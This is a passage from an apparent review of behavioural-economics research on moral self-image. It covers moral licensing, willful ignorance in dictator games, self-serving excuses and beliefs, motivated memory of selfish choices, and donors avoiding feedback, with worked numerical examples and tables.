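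When all the recipients were private, 59% of students gave, and when all were public, 57% did. When some were public and others private, students were more likely to give in public than in private. Compared with when all were private, the odds of giving in private were 45% lower when one recipient was public and 79% lower when four were.

Each student made ten yes-or-no decisions, which allows 1,024 combinations. Only 10 of these fit the model, yet 134 of the 179 students chose one of them. However, 51 of those 134 either always gave or never gave, so their choices show no licensing. The totals fit the model less well. When ratings were worth more, students gave less overall with two public recipients than when all recipients were private or all were public. In the worked example, though, mixing private and public recipients never reduces the total below these extremes.

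The image rewards in this experiment were money, with students earning 3 or 5 yuan for each point the observers awarded. The students and observers were anonymous to each other. Hong and colleagues chose this design so that each extra rating point would be worth the same amount. The results show that people can work out how a good public record protects them when reputation earns them money, but the experiment didn't directly test whether people excuse themselves in the same way. The students also made all their decisions at the same time, so none of them did one good deed and then faced a new choice.

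Hong and colleagues adapt the model to a sequence of deeds in which people can be their own audience. Suppose the 60 people in 100 who score above 4 have just helped, and then unexpectedly receive an identical request. If only those above 6 help again, they will see themselves as an 8 on average, and those who stop as a 5. Helping again therefore improves self-image by 3 points, which is exactly what someone with a score of 6 loses by helping. So only 40 people help the second time, although 60 would have helped if the second request had come first.

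### When to expect each pattern

Consistency is most likely when people freely choose the first deed, when it requires some sacrifice, and when refusing the next one would look bad. The evidence is strongest for free choice, but it comes mainly from one online experiment. The evidence for sacrifice is weaker because of the forced donations, and the point about refusal is mostly theoretical. Hofmeier and Strang cite two encouraging studies from outside the laboratory. In one, paying students in India to recycle plastic increased their donations to environmental causes. In the other, reports on households' water use also reduced their electricity use. Neither study shows that self-image was responsible, since the students and households may simply have become more aware of the environment.

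In theory, licensing is clearly most likely when the same people see both deeds and the first has already given them a good impression, but the evidence from real audiences is still thin. In private, licensing should be most likely when even kind people often refuse, but the average effect in private is close to zero.

The time between requests may also matter. Hofmeier and Strang describe an experiment by Jan Schmitz in which people donated less the second time, especially when the requests came within a day instead of a week apart. Bénabou and Tirole's account might imply that a longer gap strengthens licensing, because a gift becomes more useful as evidence once people have forgotten why they gave it. But people may also feel they can afford only so much in one day. In related work by Schmitz and others, repeated requests still increased total donations, so a charity can gain from asking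 again even if people give less each time.

Cleansing, which *Does helping now excuse cheating later?* describes as a way to recover lost self-worth, should be most likely when a bad deed makes people doubt their kindness without convincing them that they are unkind. If cleansing were common, licensing experiments should find larger effects when they compare people who did something good with people who did something bad than when they use a neutral comparison group, because people who did something bad would be trying to make up for it. In Rotella and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations in comparisons with people who did something bad and 0.14 in comparisons with a neutral group, a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues' model also gives less support to cleansing than its terminology suggests. In this model, people who refuse one request may agree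 to a much easier one, but they are less likely to agree than if nobody had made the first request, because the refusal limits how good they can now look.

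## Avoiding and bending evidence before the choice

A shopper who suspects that a cheap shirt came from a sweatshop could look up the factory before paying. If it did, they must either leave the shirt behind or buy it and learn that they don't much mind. If they never look, they can buy the shirt and still believe that they would have left it behind had they known. Declining information about how one's choice affects others, when it is free or easy to get, is called *willful ignorance*. People who already have the information can protect their good opinion of themselves by giving it whatever weight suits them.

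### Refusing free information

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave dictators a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. The other person's payment depended on which of two equally likely situations applied:

| | Dictator gets | Other person gets if interests conflict | Other person gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

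Dictators could find out which situation they were in by clicking a button. It cost nothing, and the other person would never know whether they had clicked.

Anyone willing to give up $1 so that the other person gets $4 more has a good reason to click. If the dictator doesn't click, both options give the other person $3 on average, so paying $1 for option B achieves nothing. A dictator who clicks can choose B when it helps the other person and A when it doesn't. If they value each dollar the other person receives at 50 cents, choosing B in a conflict gains them $2 − $1 = $1, so clicking is worth 50 cents on average. Completely selfish dictators neither gain nor lose by clicking.

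In a separate group of 19 dictators who knew that there was a conflict, 74% chose B, which suggests that only about a quarter of dictators would be indifferent to the information. Yet 44% of the 32 dictators who could click to see the information did not, and nearly all of those took the $6. These groups are so small that the gap between 26% and 44% could easily be due to chance. But Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found a larger gap, with 22% choosing selfishly when they knew the payoffs and 53% avoiding the information when they could. Their experiment was double-blind, so the dictators had little reason to worry about what the experimenters would think.

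The pattern has held up well since then. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, people made the altruistic choice 55% of the time when researchers told them the consequences and 39% of the time when they could avoid finding out. Avoidance depends a lot on the setting, though. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) report rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, with a median of 44%, and can't explain much of the variation.

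People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who received the information automatically. This suggests that avoiders are more selfish than average, but not by a huge amount. If looking doesn't itself change what people do, these averages imply that about 45% of avoiders would have made the altruistic choice if they had known the facts:

0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 45% ≈ 55%

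The calculation is rough because the averages come from many different experiments. But it suggests that many people who don't look are willing to help when they know help is needed.

### Why ignorance doesn't give people away

Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, show that people can protect their self-image by not finding out whether their choice harms someone, even if they draw the correct conclusion from their own ignorance. This works because people who choose ignorance vary in how selfish they are, so ignorance doesn't prove that someone is selfish, as knowingly harming someone does.

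Suppose that 20 of 100 dictators are caring (scoring 10 for how much they care about others), 50 are lukewarm (6) and 30 are selfish (0). Caring and lukewarm people would give up 10 cents to see themselves as one point more caring. Selfish people want only money, so they have no reason to look or not to look, and 20 of the 30 look out of curiosity.

In a conflict, caring people are happy to choose B. Lukewarm people get 40 cents' worth of pleasure from the other person's gain, so giving up $1 feels like losing 60 cents. The following pattern is then stable:

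| What the dictator does | Who does it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look, takes $6 | 50 lukewarm, 10 selfish | 5 |
| Looks, finds agreement, takes $6 | 20 caring, 20 selfish | 5 |
| Looks, finds a conflict, takes $5 | 20 caring | 10 |
| Looks, finds a conflict, takes $6 | 20 selfish | 0 |

A lukewarm person who doesn't look sees themselves as a 5, which is worth 50 cents. If they look and find that interests agree, they get the same 50 cents. If they find a conflict, taking the $6 would make them see themselves as a 0, so they choose B, which is worth $1 − $0.60 = 40 cents. Looking is therefore worth 45 cents on average, slightly less than the 50 cents from not looking.

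If everyone already knew there was a conflict, the lukewarm people would choose B, bringing the total choosing it to 70 in 100. Those 70 would have an average score of about 7, worth 71 cents, which is more than the 60 cents a lukewarm person loses by choosing B. When people have to click a button to find out, 60 don't look, and only 20 would end up choosing B in a conflict. The lukewarm people can truthfully tell themselves that they would have done the right thing if they had known. With the button, they don't look because doing the right thing would cost them more than it is worth.

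A second pattern is also stable. If people took ignorance as proof of selfishness, all the lukewarm people would look. Only the ten incurious selfish people would stay ignorant, so that inference would be correct. The theory therefore allows willful ignorance but does not guarantee it, and which pattern occurs depends on how people interpret ignorance.

People seem to judge wilful ignorance fairly leniently. In an experiment reported in an earlier draft of the paper, *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), recipients rated a dictator who took the larger payment without checking how it affected the recipient as more "social" than one who took it knowing that it left the recipient worse off. However, the recipients were judging other people, and the theory is about how people judge themselves.

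Seeking information can sometimes make people look selfish. Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, told participants which of two options was fair and which favoured themselves, but not how much money was involved. Observers expected people who asked for the amounts to be much more selfish than they turned out to be. The amounts could only show how much fairness would cost, so asking made it look as if a person's fairness depended on the price, much as opening the newspaper's envelope looked disloyal. In the game with the button, by contrast, people need to look to find out how to help. Grossman and Hua also mention a few people who avoided learning their *own* payoffs, apparently so that they would not be tempted to act selfishly.

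### Looking after the choice, and paying not to look

If ignorance protects people from a difficult choice, they should have less use for it once they have chosen. Grossman and van der Weele tested this at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some dictators could look before choosing between A and B. Others first had to say what they would choose in each situation, and could look only afterwards. In the first group 54% did not look, compared with 26% in the second.

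Only the first group could use the information to make their choice. Someone who wants good outcomes should be at least as keen to look before choosing as after. Self-signaling explains why the opposite happened, because people who have already said what they would do in a conflict have nothing left to hide from themselves. But having to think through both situations may also have made the second group more curious about which one was real.

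Self-signaling also implies that some people would pay to remain ignorant. In a second experiment, in Frankfurt, dictators had to choose actively whether to look. When ignorance cost €0.50, 4 of 33 (12%) still chose it, but that is a small number, and a few could have clicked the wrong button. The dictators' own explanations are more revealing. Of the 11 who remained ignorant when looking was free, three said they wanted to avoid a "bad conscience" and two wanted to avoid "having to be nice". But three dictators who had knowingly chosen the selfish option falsely said afterwards that they hadn't looked, so at least some cared what the experimenters thought.

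Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, measured the demand for ignorance at different prices. Participants could open an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing. They then chose between donating the contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Bénabou and Henkel report that slightly under half left the envelope closed when opening it was free, about 30% when keeping it closed cost 10 cents, and about 70% when opening it cost 10 cents.

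Ten cents is little compared with a possible $10 donation, so most people can't have had strong feelings about looking. A small charge may also give people an excuse not to look, because they can tell themselves they are saving money. Bénabou and Henkel describe a market experiment by Katharina Momsen and Markus Ohndorf that fits this idea. Buyers did not avoid free information about the harm their purchases caused, but some began to avoid it when it cost €0.02. The 30% who gave up money to keep the envelope closed are better evidence of a real wish not to know, since laziness explains their choice only if avoiding the effort of looking was worth at least 10 cents to them.

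Small payments for looking at information may therefore reduce ignorance. Messages about social norms made no significant difference in Serra-Garcia and Szech's experiments.

*Inconvenient Truths* (2014) reports that dictators remained ignorant more often when the fair option cost them more. The same happens in the three-type example. If choosing B felt like losing 40 cents instead of 60, looking would be worth 55 cents on average and the lukewarm people would look. But the paper also found that the size of the other person's benefit had little effect. This fits the theory poorly, because a larger benefit should make choosing B feel like a smaller loss to anyone who cares even a little.

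### How much avoidance is about image

People might also fail to click because they are lazy, confused or not paying attention. To measure this, Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, kept the game the same but gave the dictator's payment to a third person. The decision-maker now had no money at stake and so could not be selfish. Anyone who wanted to look fair could click and choose the fair option, so concern for image gave them no reason to avoid the information.

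Many people still avoided the information. In the first of six studies, 67% avoided it in the ordinary game and about 54% did so in the new version. Image therefore accounts for 13 of the 67 percentage points, or 19% of the avoidance. Across the six studies, which were part of a project with 6,421 participants, the share of avoidance due to image ranged from 14% to 34%.

Comparing avoidance with selfishness, as many earlier researchers did, makes image look about twice as important, because people who would have been generous can also skip the button out of laziness and then take the larger payment without much thought. In the first study, 33% of people were selfish when they knew about the conflict, so researchers using this comparison might attribute the other 34 points of avoidance to image.

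The results don't seem to come from people paying less attention when their own money wasn't at stake, which would have made the control condition misleading. To check this, Exley and Kessler ran another version in which the decision-maker received both payments. Avoidance was 55%, almost the same as when both payments went to other people.

The subtraction counts only people whose concern for image changed their choice. Someone who was too lazy to click, but would also have avoided clicking to protect their self-image, counts as lazy. The estimates also combine self-image with any wish to impress the experimenters, so the share due to self-image alone could be smaller.

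Exley and Kessler's results also weaken an argument for self-image based on defaults. Zachary Grossman had found that ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and almost disappeared when they had to act to avoid looking. Bénabou and Henkel take this as a sign of self-image, since it is harder to feel altruistic after actively refusing to find out. Requiring an active choice cut avoidance from 65% to 21% in Exley and Kessler's ordinary game, but it also cut avoidance from 45% to 20% in a version where the decision-maker had no money at stake. Much of the effect of defaults must therefore come from something other than self-image, such as making the button harder to overlook.

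### Guilt and strangers in 20 countries

In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) tested 7,978 people to see whether some societies rely on guilt to encourage generosity and others on shame. Some participants knew how their choice would affect the other person, some could avoid finding out, and some knew that other participants would see their choice under a pseudonym. According to Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, 60% chose generously when they had full information, compared with 41% when they could avoid it. People were more generous with full information in every country, while being observed made a negligible difference overall.

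The gap between 60% and 41% doesn't show that guilt was responsible, because some participants may just not have bothered to look. The better evidence is that people more prone to guilt responded more strongly to the information, but the response was not stronger in countries whose people were more prone to guilt.

Guilt is also not quite the same as concern for self-image. A person can be certain that they are kind and still feel terrible about hurting someone. They might avoid information to spare themselves that feeling, even if they would learn nothing about their character from it. The experiment does suggest that people behave better when they know the consequences, even if no one is watching. But the onlookers here were strangers, and Molho expects that people who could act on someone's reputation later would have a much stronger effect.

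### Staying away from the request

Some people avoid the choice altogether. Bénabou and Henkel describe experiments by Edward Lazear and colleagues in which people could either play a dictator game or take a smaller sum and leave, in which case the other person got nothing. A selfish person should play and keep everything, and a generous person should play and share. But many people took the smaller sum, even though most gave something when they had to play. In a similar experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, about 28% of dictators gave up a $10 game to leave quietly with $9. The other person would then never know there had been a game, so these dictators may have been avoiding that person's judgement as well as their own.

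Maja Adena and Steffen Huck studied a less public request, an appeal for disadvantaged schoolchildren shown to people booking opera tickets online. To continue without giving, some customers had to tick a box saying either "No, thank you" or that they had already donated. Others could continue without ticking anything, and they donated less. The opera house could see who had donated in both cases, so Bénabou and Henkel conclude that reputation can't explain the difference. Customers who tick a box may find it harder to forget that they refused. But they are also more likely to notice the appeal, as Exley and Kessler's results on active choice would suggest.

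### Risk and ratings as reasons not to give

Donors can reasonably worry that a charity will waste their money, but they can also use that worry as an excuse not to give. Christine Exley's *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016) distinguishes the two by changing what people would get instead of the donation.

Suppose someone values $20 for a charity as much as $10 for themselves. They are then offered a gamble that gives the charity a 50% chance of $20. If they value this gamble as much as a guaranteed $10 donation, the risk has halved the donation's value to them. To be consistent, they should also value the gamble as much as $5 for themselves. If they would give it up for only $3 for themselves, they are discounting the donation more heavily for risk when they stand to gain from doing so.

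Exley found this kind of inconsistency. People responded to risk in much the same way for their own money and the charity's when they weren't choosing between the two. When they had to choose, they became more averse to risks to the charity's money and less averse to risks to their own. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain this, because the gamble is equally risky whatever the alternative.

The comparison depends on measuring the first exchange rate correctly. If the person in the example really valued $25 for the charity the same as $10 for themselves, the gamble would be worth only $4 to them, and an honest answer would look like an excuse. But this kind of error would also affect choices about donations that carry no risk, while an excuse based on risk should affect choices only when there is risk.

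Exley applied the same reasoning to charity ratings in *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give* (2020). A poor rating is a good reason to choose a different charity, but people are using it as an excuse if it deters them more when they could keep the money than when they could give it to another charity. Exley found evidence that people do this. Publishing ratings could therefore direct donations to better charities while also giving some people an excuse to donate less.

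### Convenient mistakes and searches that stop early

A person can also get the facts wrong in their own favour. Grossman and Hua describe *Motivated Errors*, a 2024 paper by Exley and Judd Kessler, as careful evidence that people make self-serving mistakes in many kinds of confusing decisions. For example, a person might have to add up several small sums that a charity would receive before deciding whether to take money for themselves instead. Someone who is just bad at arithmetic should make the same mistakes when choosing between two charities. If someone underestimates the total mainly when they could take money for themselves, the mistake helps them justify a selfish choice.

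People can bend evidence more easily when they know what they stand to gain before they assess it. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Uri Gneezy and colleagues in which advisers recommended investments to clients and earned a commission on one of them. Advisers who learned about the commission before assessing the investments were more likely to recommend that one than advisers who learned about it afterwards. The difference appeared only when the investments' risks left room for argument. Advisers who knew about the commission from the start were also more likely to choose that investment for themselves, which suggests they had come to believe their own advice.

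People can also choose when to stop gathering evidence. In an experiment by Carl Heese and Si Chen, participants received information about whether a profitable choice would harm someone else, and they stopped sooner when the information so far suggested that it would not. Suppose each clue is right two times in three, and someone stops at the first clue that suggests the choice is harmless. If the choice is harmful, they still have a 70% chance of finding such a clue within three attempts, after which they can say that they looked into it.

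Ciril Bosch-Rosa and colleagues found that investors whose losses would be shared by other people thought a project more likely to succeed than did investors who bore the losses themselves. They saw the same evidence, and accurate answers earned them money. The investors who shared their losses also invested more, and the researchers attribute about a third of the increase to their optimism. Investors showed no such bias when they were protected from losses and nobody else bore them, so the optimism wasn't just hope for a good outcome.

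In another experiment, where other people shared both the gains and the losses, investors showed no bias on average, but those who had earlier given money in a dictator game were biased. This fits the idea that the bias protects self-image, because people who know they are selfish, or don't mind being so, don't need to believe that the risk is small.

### Thinking the worst of other people

It is easier to justify taking money from someone who seems dishonest. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Rafael Di Tella and colleagues tested whether people think badly of others for this reason. They used a dictator game in which the other player could accept a side payment that reduced the total available to both. The researchers let some dictators take more of the money than others. These dictators took more, and they were also more likely to believe that the other player had accepted the side payment,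 even though there was a prize for accurate answers.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020), Nadja Ging-Jehli, Florian Schneider and Roberto Weber let players take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from harming them. Players had a motive to expect harm, since it would make taking the money look like self-defence. But their expectations were no more negative than those of people with nothing to gain.

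Di Tella and colleagues compared two groups of dictators who could both profit from taking money. Without a neutral group for comparison, the difference between them doesn't show which group was wrong. The dictators who could take more might have been too cynical, or those who could take less might have been too trusting.

Excuses about risk may be more common because they don't require a false belief. A donor can know exactly how likely a charity is to fail and give that chance more weight when their own money is at stake. To use someone else's dishonesty as an excuse, a donor has to get a fact wrong, and participants in these experiments lost money by doing so. Outside the laboratory, people rarely lose anything by misjudging a stranger, and others around them may make the same misjudgment. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that biased beliefs are much easier to keep when all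 of one's peers share them.

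## Memory and later evidence after the deed

Two years after giving $200 to a charity that installs village water pumps, a donor reads that auditors found most of the pumps broken. The donor may now wonder whether the gift helped anyone and what it shows about the kind of person they are. If their memory has faded, they may also wonder how much they gave. The audit is good evidence about the pumps, weak evidence about the donor's character and no evidence about the size of the gift, though people easily confuse these questions.

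### What a bad audit shows

Suppose the donor was 80% sure that the charity worked, and that auditors would write such a report about 80% of charities that don't work and 20% of those that do. Of 100 charities like this one, 16 of the 80 that work would get a bad report, and so would 16 of the 20 that don't. The donor should now be 50% sure that the charity works:

P(works | bad report) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

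A donor who decides that the auditors were careless might judge the report to be only twice as likely for a charity that doesn't work as for one that does, instead of four times as likely. They would end up 67% sure that the charity works. A donor who ignored the report would stay 80% sure.

A donor who is 67% sure isn't necessarily biased, because they may have good reasons to doubt the auditors. But it would suggest bias if they would give the same report full weight when it was about a charity they had never supported. Christine Exley found that before giving, people can use a charity's poor rating as an excuse to keep their money. After giving, they have a reason to think the charity is better than it is.

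The broken pumps don't change how much the donor cared at the time, and they are evidence about it only if caring people choose charities more carefully. Suppose that 60 of 100 donors care, and that 85% of these picked a charity that works, compared with 72.5% of the others, which gives the earlier overall figure of 80%. The audit should then lower the donor's belief that they care from 60% to about 54%. If caring people choose no better than anyone else, the belief should stay at 60%.

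How the donor responds to the audit may show much more about whether they care. Suppose 80% of caring donors would look into a bad report and move their next gift if it held up, but only 30% of uncaring donors would. A donor who starts out 60% sure that they care should become 80% sure if they look into the report and 30% sure if they don't. Under true interpretation, where people correctly discount their own wish for good news, this gap would shrink if uncaring donors also looked into reports to feel better about themselves. But even a donor who only wanted to feel kind would still have a reason to take the audit seriously.

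Someone who takes their own reasoning at face value has the easier option of deciding that the auditors were careless. They won't think of themselves as ignoring the report, because as far as they can tell they have judged it on its merits. They can go on believing both that the pumps work and that they care. So the wish for a good self-image could lead a donor either to defend the charity or to change course. Bénabou and Henkel make a similar point about avoiding information, arguing that both "positive thinking" and "know thyself" can be stable habits.

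### Remembering selfish choices

A donor could also protect their self-image by remembering the gift as larger than it was, or by forgetting the appeals they turned down. To test for this, researchers need a record of what people really did, which dictator games provide.

Saucet and Villeval (2019), in *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games*, had participants in Lyon play 12 of these games. In one, the dictator could keep 25 points and leave the other person 3, or keep 23 and leave 11. After eight minutes of solving mazes, the dictators saw each game again with the other person's amount missing from the chosen option, and tried to recall it. Some earned money for accurate answers and some didn't. In one version a computer had picked the options, so the dictators weren't responsible for them. The table shows how often they were right to within one point:

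| Who chose | Paid for accuracy | Generous option | Selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Yes | 32% | 23% |
| Dictator | No | 25% | 24% |
| Computer | Yes | 16% | 19% |

Saucet and Villeval conclude that people remember their generous choices better than their selfish ones. Paying people for remembering improved recall only for generous choices, so they also think that people who are paid put the extra effort into the choices they are proud of. But the gap between 32% and 23% is not firmly established. It could easily have been due to chance in a rank test comparing each dictator's averages, though it was significant in a regression that used all 948 answers and allowed for differences between games and between people.

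To check whether selfish dictators had paid no attention to what the other person got, the researchers asked another group of dictators to recall their own amounts. They were right 42% of the time after generous choices and 28% after selfish ones, although selfish people presumably care about their own earnings. Generous choices may also have been easier to remember because they were unusual. Dictators took the selfish option 69% of the time, whereas the computer picked it in just over half of cases, so neither option would have stood out when the computer chose.

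The dictators' errors weren't clearly self-serving. After selfish choices, 55% of the errors were too high, compared with 32% after generous ones, but the gap was wider when the computer chose, at 62% and 24%. Selfish options left the other person a smaller amount, and a small number has more room for wrong guesses above it than below.

Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, found self-flattering errors in memory. In five experiments, participants divided money with each of five strangers, took a short numeracy test, and then recalled the average share they had given, earning more if they were accurate. In four of the experiments, they had said beforehand what they thought was fair. Those who then gave less than their own standard remembered being more generous than they were, by 0.30 to 0.54 standard deviations. Those who met their standard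 showed no such bias, even when the standard was low and they had given little.

Innocent guessing doesn't seem to fully explain this result. People who can't remember what they gave might assume they gave what they think is fair, which would raise the estimates of those who gave less. But it should also lower the estimates of those who gave more, and Carlson and colleagues found that those people remembered accurately on average.

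The last experiment took away the choice. Each participant had to move a slider to the amounts that an earlier participant had freely chosen, and knew that they had no say in them. They later rated how responsible they felt:

| | People | Average overstatement of generosity (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely, met own standard | 478 | 0.02 |
| Chose freely, fell short of it | 231 | 0.40 |
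| Had no choice, fell short, felt partly responsible | 79 | 0.50 |
| Had no choice, fell short, felt no responsibility | 138 | 0.05 |

As a group, the people whom the researchers forced to fall short still overstated their generosity by 0.28 standard deviations. Only those who felt partly responsible did so, which fits a wish to protect their self-image. But the researchers didn't assign who felt responsible, and people who feel responsible for an amount they didn't choose may be unusual in other ways, as Carlson and colleagues acknowledge.

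A better comparison uses 181 pairs of people who gave identical amounts. In each pair, one partner freely fell short of their own standard and the other had to copy them. Those who chose freely overstated their generosity by 0.42 standard deviations, and those who copied overstated theirs by 0.11, which could be chance. This deals with the problem of small numbers, because both partners had the same numbers to remember. The design was still imperfect because the researchers tested the free group first and the other group later, instead of assigning people at random.

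Some participants may have remembered correctly and lied. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely because lying cost participants money and the researchers could check their answers. But people do sometimes tell researchers things that the records contradict, like the dictators in Frankfurt who falsely said they hadn't looked. Those who had fallen short were also less confident in their memories. This suggests that many of them weren't sure what they had given and guessed in their own favour, a milder kind of self-deception than a vivid false memory.

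In Bénabou and Tirole's account, people act well now because they will later have only their deeds to judge themselves by. Misremembering those deeds is a problem for the account because it weakens self-signaling, whereas forgetting one's motives strengthens it. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of forgetting one's motive, an unkind person gave because they lost 2 points by giving and expected to gain 2.25 in self-image. If there is also a one in five chance that they would later remember a refusal as a gift, giving improves their expected self-image by only 1.8 points, so they refuse.

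Minutes or hours may be too short for memory to become much distorted. Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Müller of 1,428 Kenyans who had said about ten years earlier how many children they wanted. About 29% went on to have more, and these parents were over 25 percentage points more likely than the others to overstate how many they had wanted. Perhaps their present feelings affected their memories, since few parents wish that one of their children had never been born. But paying them for accuracy made little difference, and they were less willing than other parents to see their old answer, even when they could earn money by looking.

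### A bracelet as a reminder

If people give partly to think well of themselves later, they should give more when they expect to think about the gift often. Van der Weele and von Siemens (2014), in *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt*, tested this with 122 students in Frankfurt, who could each divide €20 between themselves and the Red Cross's work in Syria. The researchers first fastened a cloth bracelet to one of each student's wrists with a metal lock. Some knew the researchers would cut it off at the door. The others had to keep it on for two weeks to collect a further €10, which the first group could collect just by coming back.

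The students who would keep the bracelet expected to remember the experiment "often", and the others "from time to time". Yet the bracelet group gave €6.86 on average, compared with €7.09 in the other group. These data rule out a large effect, but are consistent with the bracelet increasing donations by about €2. The bracelet also made no clear difference among the 92 students who gave to charity sometimes but not very often. The researchers expected these students to be least sure of their own generosity, and so to have the strongest reason to prove it.

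This is one of the more direct tests of self-signaling, because the researchers changed how much people expected to think about the gift while keeping the gift the same. The result counts against the theory, but perhaps only weakly, because everyone who came back two weeks later said they remembered their donation, with or without a bracelet. If students could already count on remembering what they gave, the bracelet added little to the evidence they would have about themselves. On Bodner and Prelec's account, a reminder shouldn't matter much anyway, since people get the good news about themselves when they give.

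Bénabou and Henkel describe a second experiment by the same researchers, in which people entered a push-up contest and learned whether they had done well or badly compared with others. Afterwards, their answers shifted in a flattering direction on how much push-ups show about fitness, how much fitness mattered to their self-image, and why they had entered. Similarly, a student who kept €18 of the €20 could look at the bracelet every day and still conclude that a laboratory experiment shows nothing about how kind they are.

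Some of this may be sensible learning. A good runner who manages only ten push-ups has a real reason to doubt that push-ups measure fitness. To show bias, researchers would need to know whether the runner would draw the same conclusion if someone else managed only ten.

### Donors who would rather not know

The donor in the audit example could have avoided the problem by never opening the report. Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, models an altruist who gets a warm glow from what they believe their gift achieved, rather than from what it actually achieved. Niehaus gives the example of someone who sponsors a child in a developing country and feels good about the child's wellbeing as they imagine it, whether or not they are right. Such a person wants some information before giving, because it can guide the gift, but avoids all feedback afterwards.

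Feedback is less useful after the money has been given, but it isn't obvious why a donor wouldn't want it. In the audit example, there is a 32% chance of a bad report, which should leave the donor 50% sure that the charity works, and a 68% chance of a good one, which should leave them 94% sure. The average, weighted by these chances, is 80%, the same as the donor's original confidence, so a donor who interprets reports correctly should not expect reading one to change their confidence on average.

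A donor could still avoid the report if losing confidence would hurt more than gaining it would please them, or if they are more optimistic than the evidence warrants. Someone who feels 95% sure that a sponsored child is thriving, when the real chance is 80%, would lose 15 points of confidence on average by finding out for certain. They would have a reason not to look only if they partly suspected they were overconfident. In an earlier version of the paper, Niehaus (2017) connects this kind of overconfidence to incomplete feedback, since a donor to a development project may never hear how it turned out.

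Discounting bad news can make reports more attractive to read. A donor who gives good reports their full weight, but bad ones only half the weight they deserve, will be 85% sure on average after reading one, 5 points more than before. Because they regularly read audits, they may also think of themselves as unusually well informed. People who are good at explaining away bad news therefore have less need to avoid it.

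In Niehaus's model, charities can raise more money by limiting particular kinds of information, and competition between charities doesn't remove that incentive. A regulator who forced them to publish everything might direct donations to better uses but reduce the total. The model shows what donors of this kind would do, but not how many donors are like this.

Some evidence suggests that donors don't simply look for the greatest effect. In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null asked more than 200 real donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, although the charities had similar missions. They did so even when Null matched gifts to some charities at a higher rate than gifts to others, so they gave up matching funds. But donors who aren't sure which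 charities work might split a gift to make it more likely that some of the money helps. The donors were also deciding about a new gift, so their choices don't show how they would react to bad news about a past one.

People may also avoid feedback for reasons unrelated to self-image. A sponsor who is certain of their own kindness might leave a letter unopened because they can't bear to read that the child is ill. Researchers could separate the explanations by telling some donors about the failure of a charity they had chosen, and others about the failure of a charity that a lottery had chosen for them. The money would be wasted in both cases, but only the failure of a charity they had chosen would reflect on the donors.

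Gödker and colleagues, whose work Bénabou and Henkel describe, made this kind of comparison with investments. People remembered too many of an asset's gains and too few of its losses if they had chosen the asset themselves, but not if the researchers had assigned it to them. Those who had chosen their asset then overestimated their ability as investors and put too much money back into it. A donor who had chosen the pump charity might keep supporting it for the same reason. But the investors were presumably protecting a belief that they were clever, and a donor who wants to feel kind may behave differently.

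### Bad news about intelligence

Researchers can study reactions to unwelcome evidence more precisely when the evidence is about intelligence, because they can give everyone the same test, randomly assign good or bad news, and calculate what each person should then believe. Bénabou and Henkel review many such experiments, including two influential ones, one by David Eil and Justin Rao and the other by Markus Möbius and colleagues.

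In Möbius and colleagues' experiment, people took an IQ test and then received four messages about whether they had scored in the top half. Each message had a 75% chance of being right. Someone who starts 50% sure of being in the top half should be 75% sure after one good message and 50% sure again after a bad one. If they treat the bad message as only 60% likely to be right, they will still be 67% sure. Eil and Rao instead told people whether they had beaten particular members of a group of ten.

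Both teams found that people gave good news roughly the weight it deserved and bad news too little. The difference disappeared when the news concerned a meaningless ranking of cards or the performance of a robot, so a general difficulty with negative information doesn't explain it. Eil and Rao found the same pattern when people learned how attractive others had rated them after speed dating. Eil and Rao also offered to reveal people's true ranks. Those who had come to think they were near the top were willing to pay to find out, while those who thought they were near the bottom wanted to be paid to look.

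Florian Zimmermann found that the bias can take time to appear. People who stated their beliefs straight after the news responded properly to both good and bad news. A month later, good news still made people more confident, but bad news had almost no effect. People who had received bad news were also less likely to remember it, or even the IQ test itself. A donor might therefore read the audit honestly and be 50% sure that evening, but drift back towards 80% by the time the next appeal arrives.

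People hadn't completely forgotten the bad news. They took more account of it when Zimmermann warned them that he would ask again in a month, or when he offered ten times as much for an accurate answer at that point. Neither change affected people who had received good news. Payment had the opposite effect in Lyon, where it improved people's memory only for choices they could be proud of. The Lyon dictators were asked after minutes instead of a month, and had different sums at stake, but it isn't clear why either difference should reverse the result.

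People can also remember bad news but forget how strong it was. Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues gave people a message about their IQ performance and told them how informative it was. Two days later, they reminded everyone of the message but told only some people again how informative it had been. Without that second reminder, people with bad news recalled it as weaker evidence than it was and kept too high an opinion of their performance. In the audit example, this would be like remembering a report as twice as likely for a failing charity as for one that isn't failing, when it was actually four times as likely.

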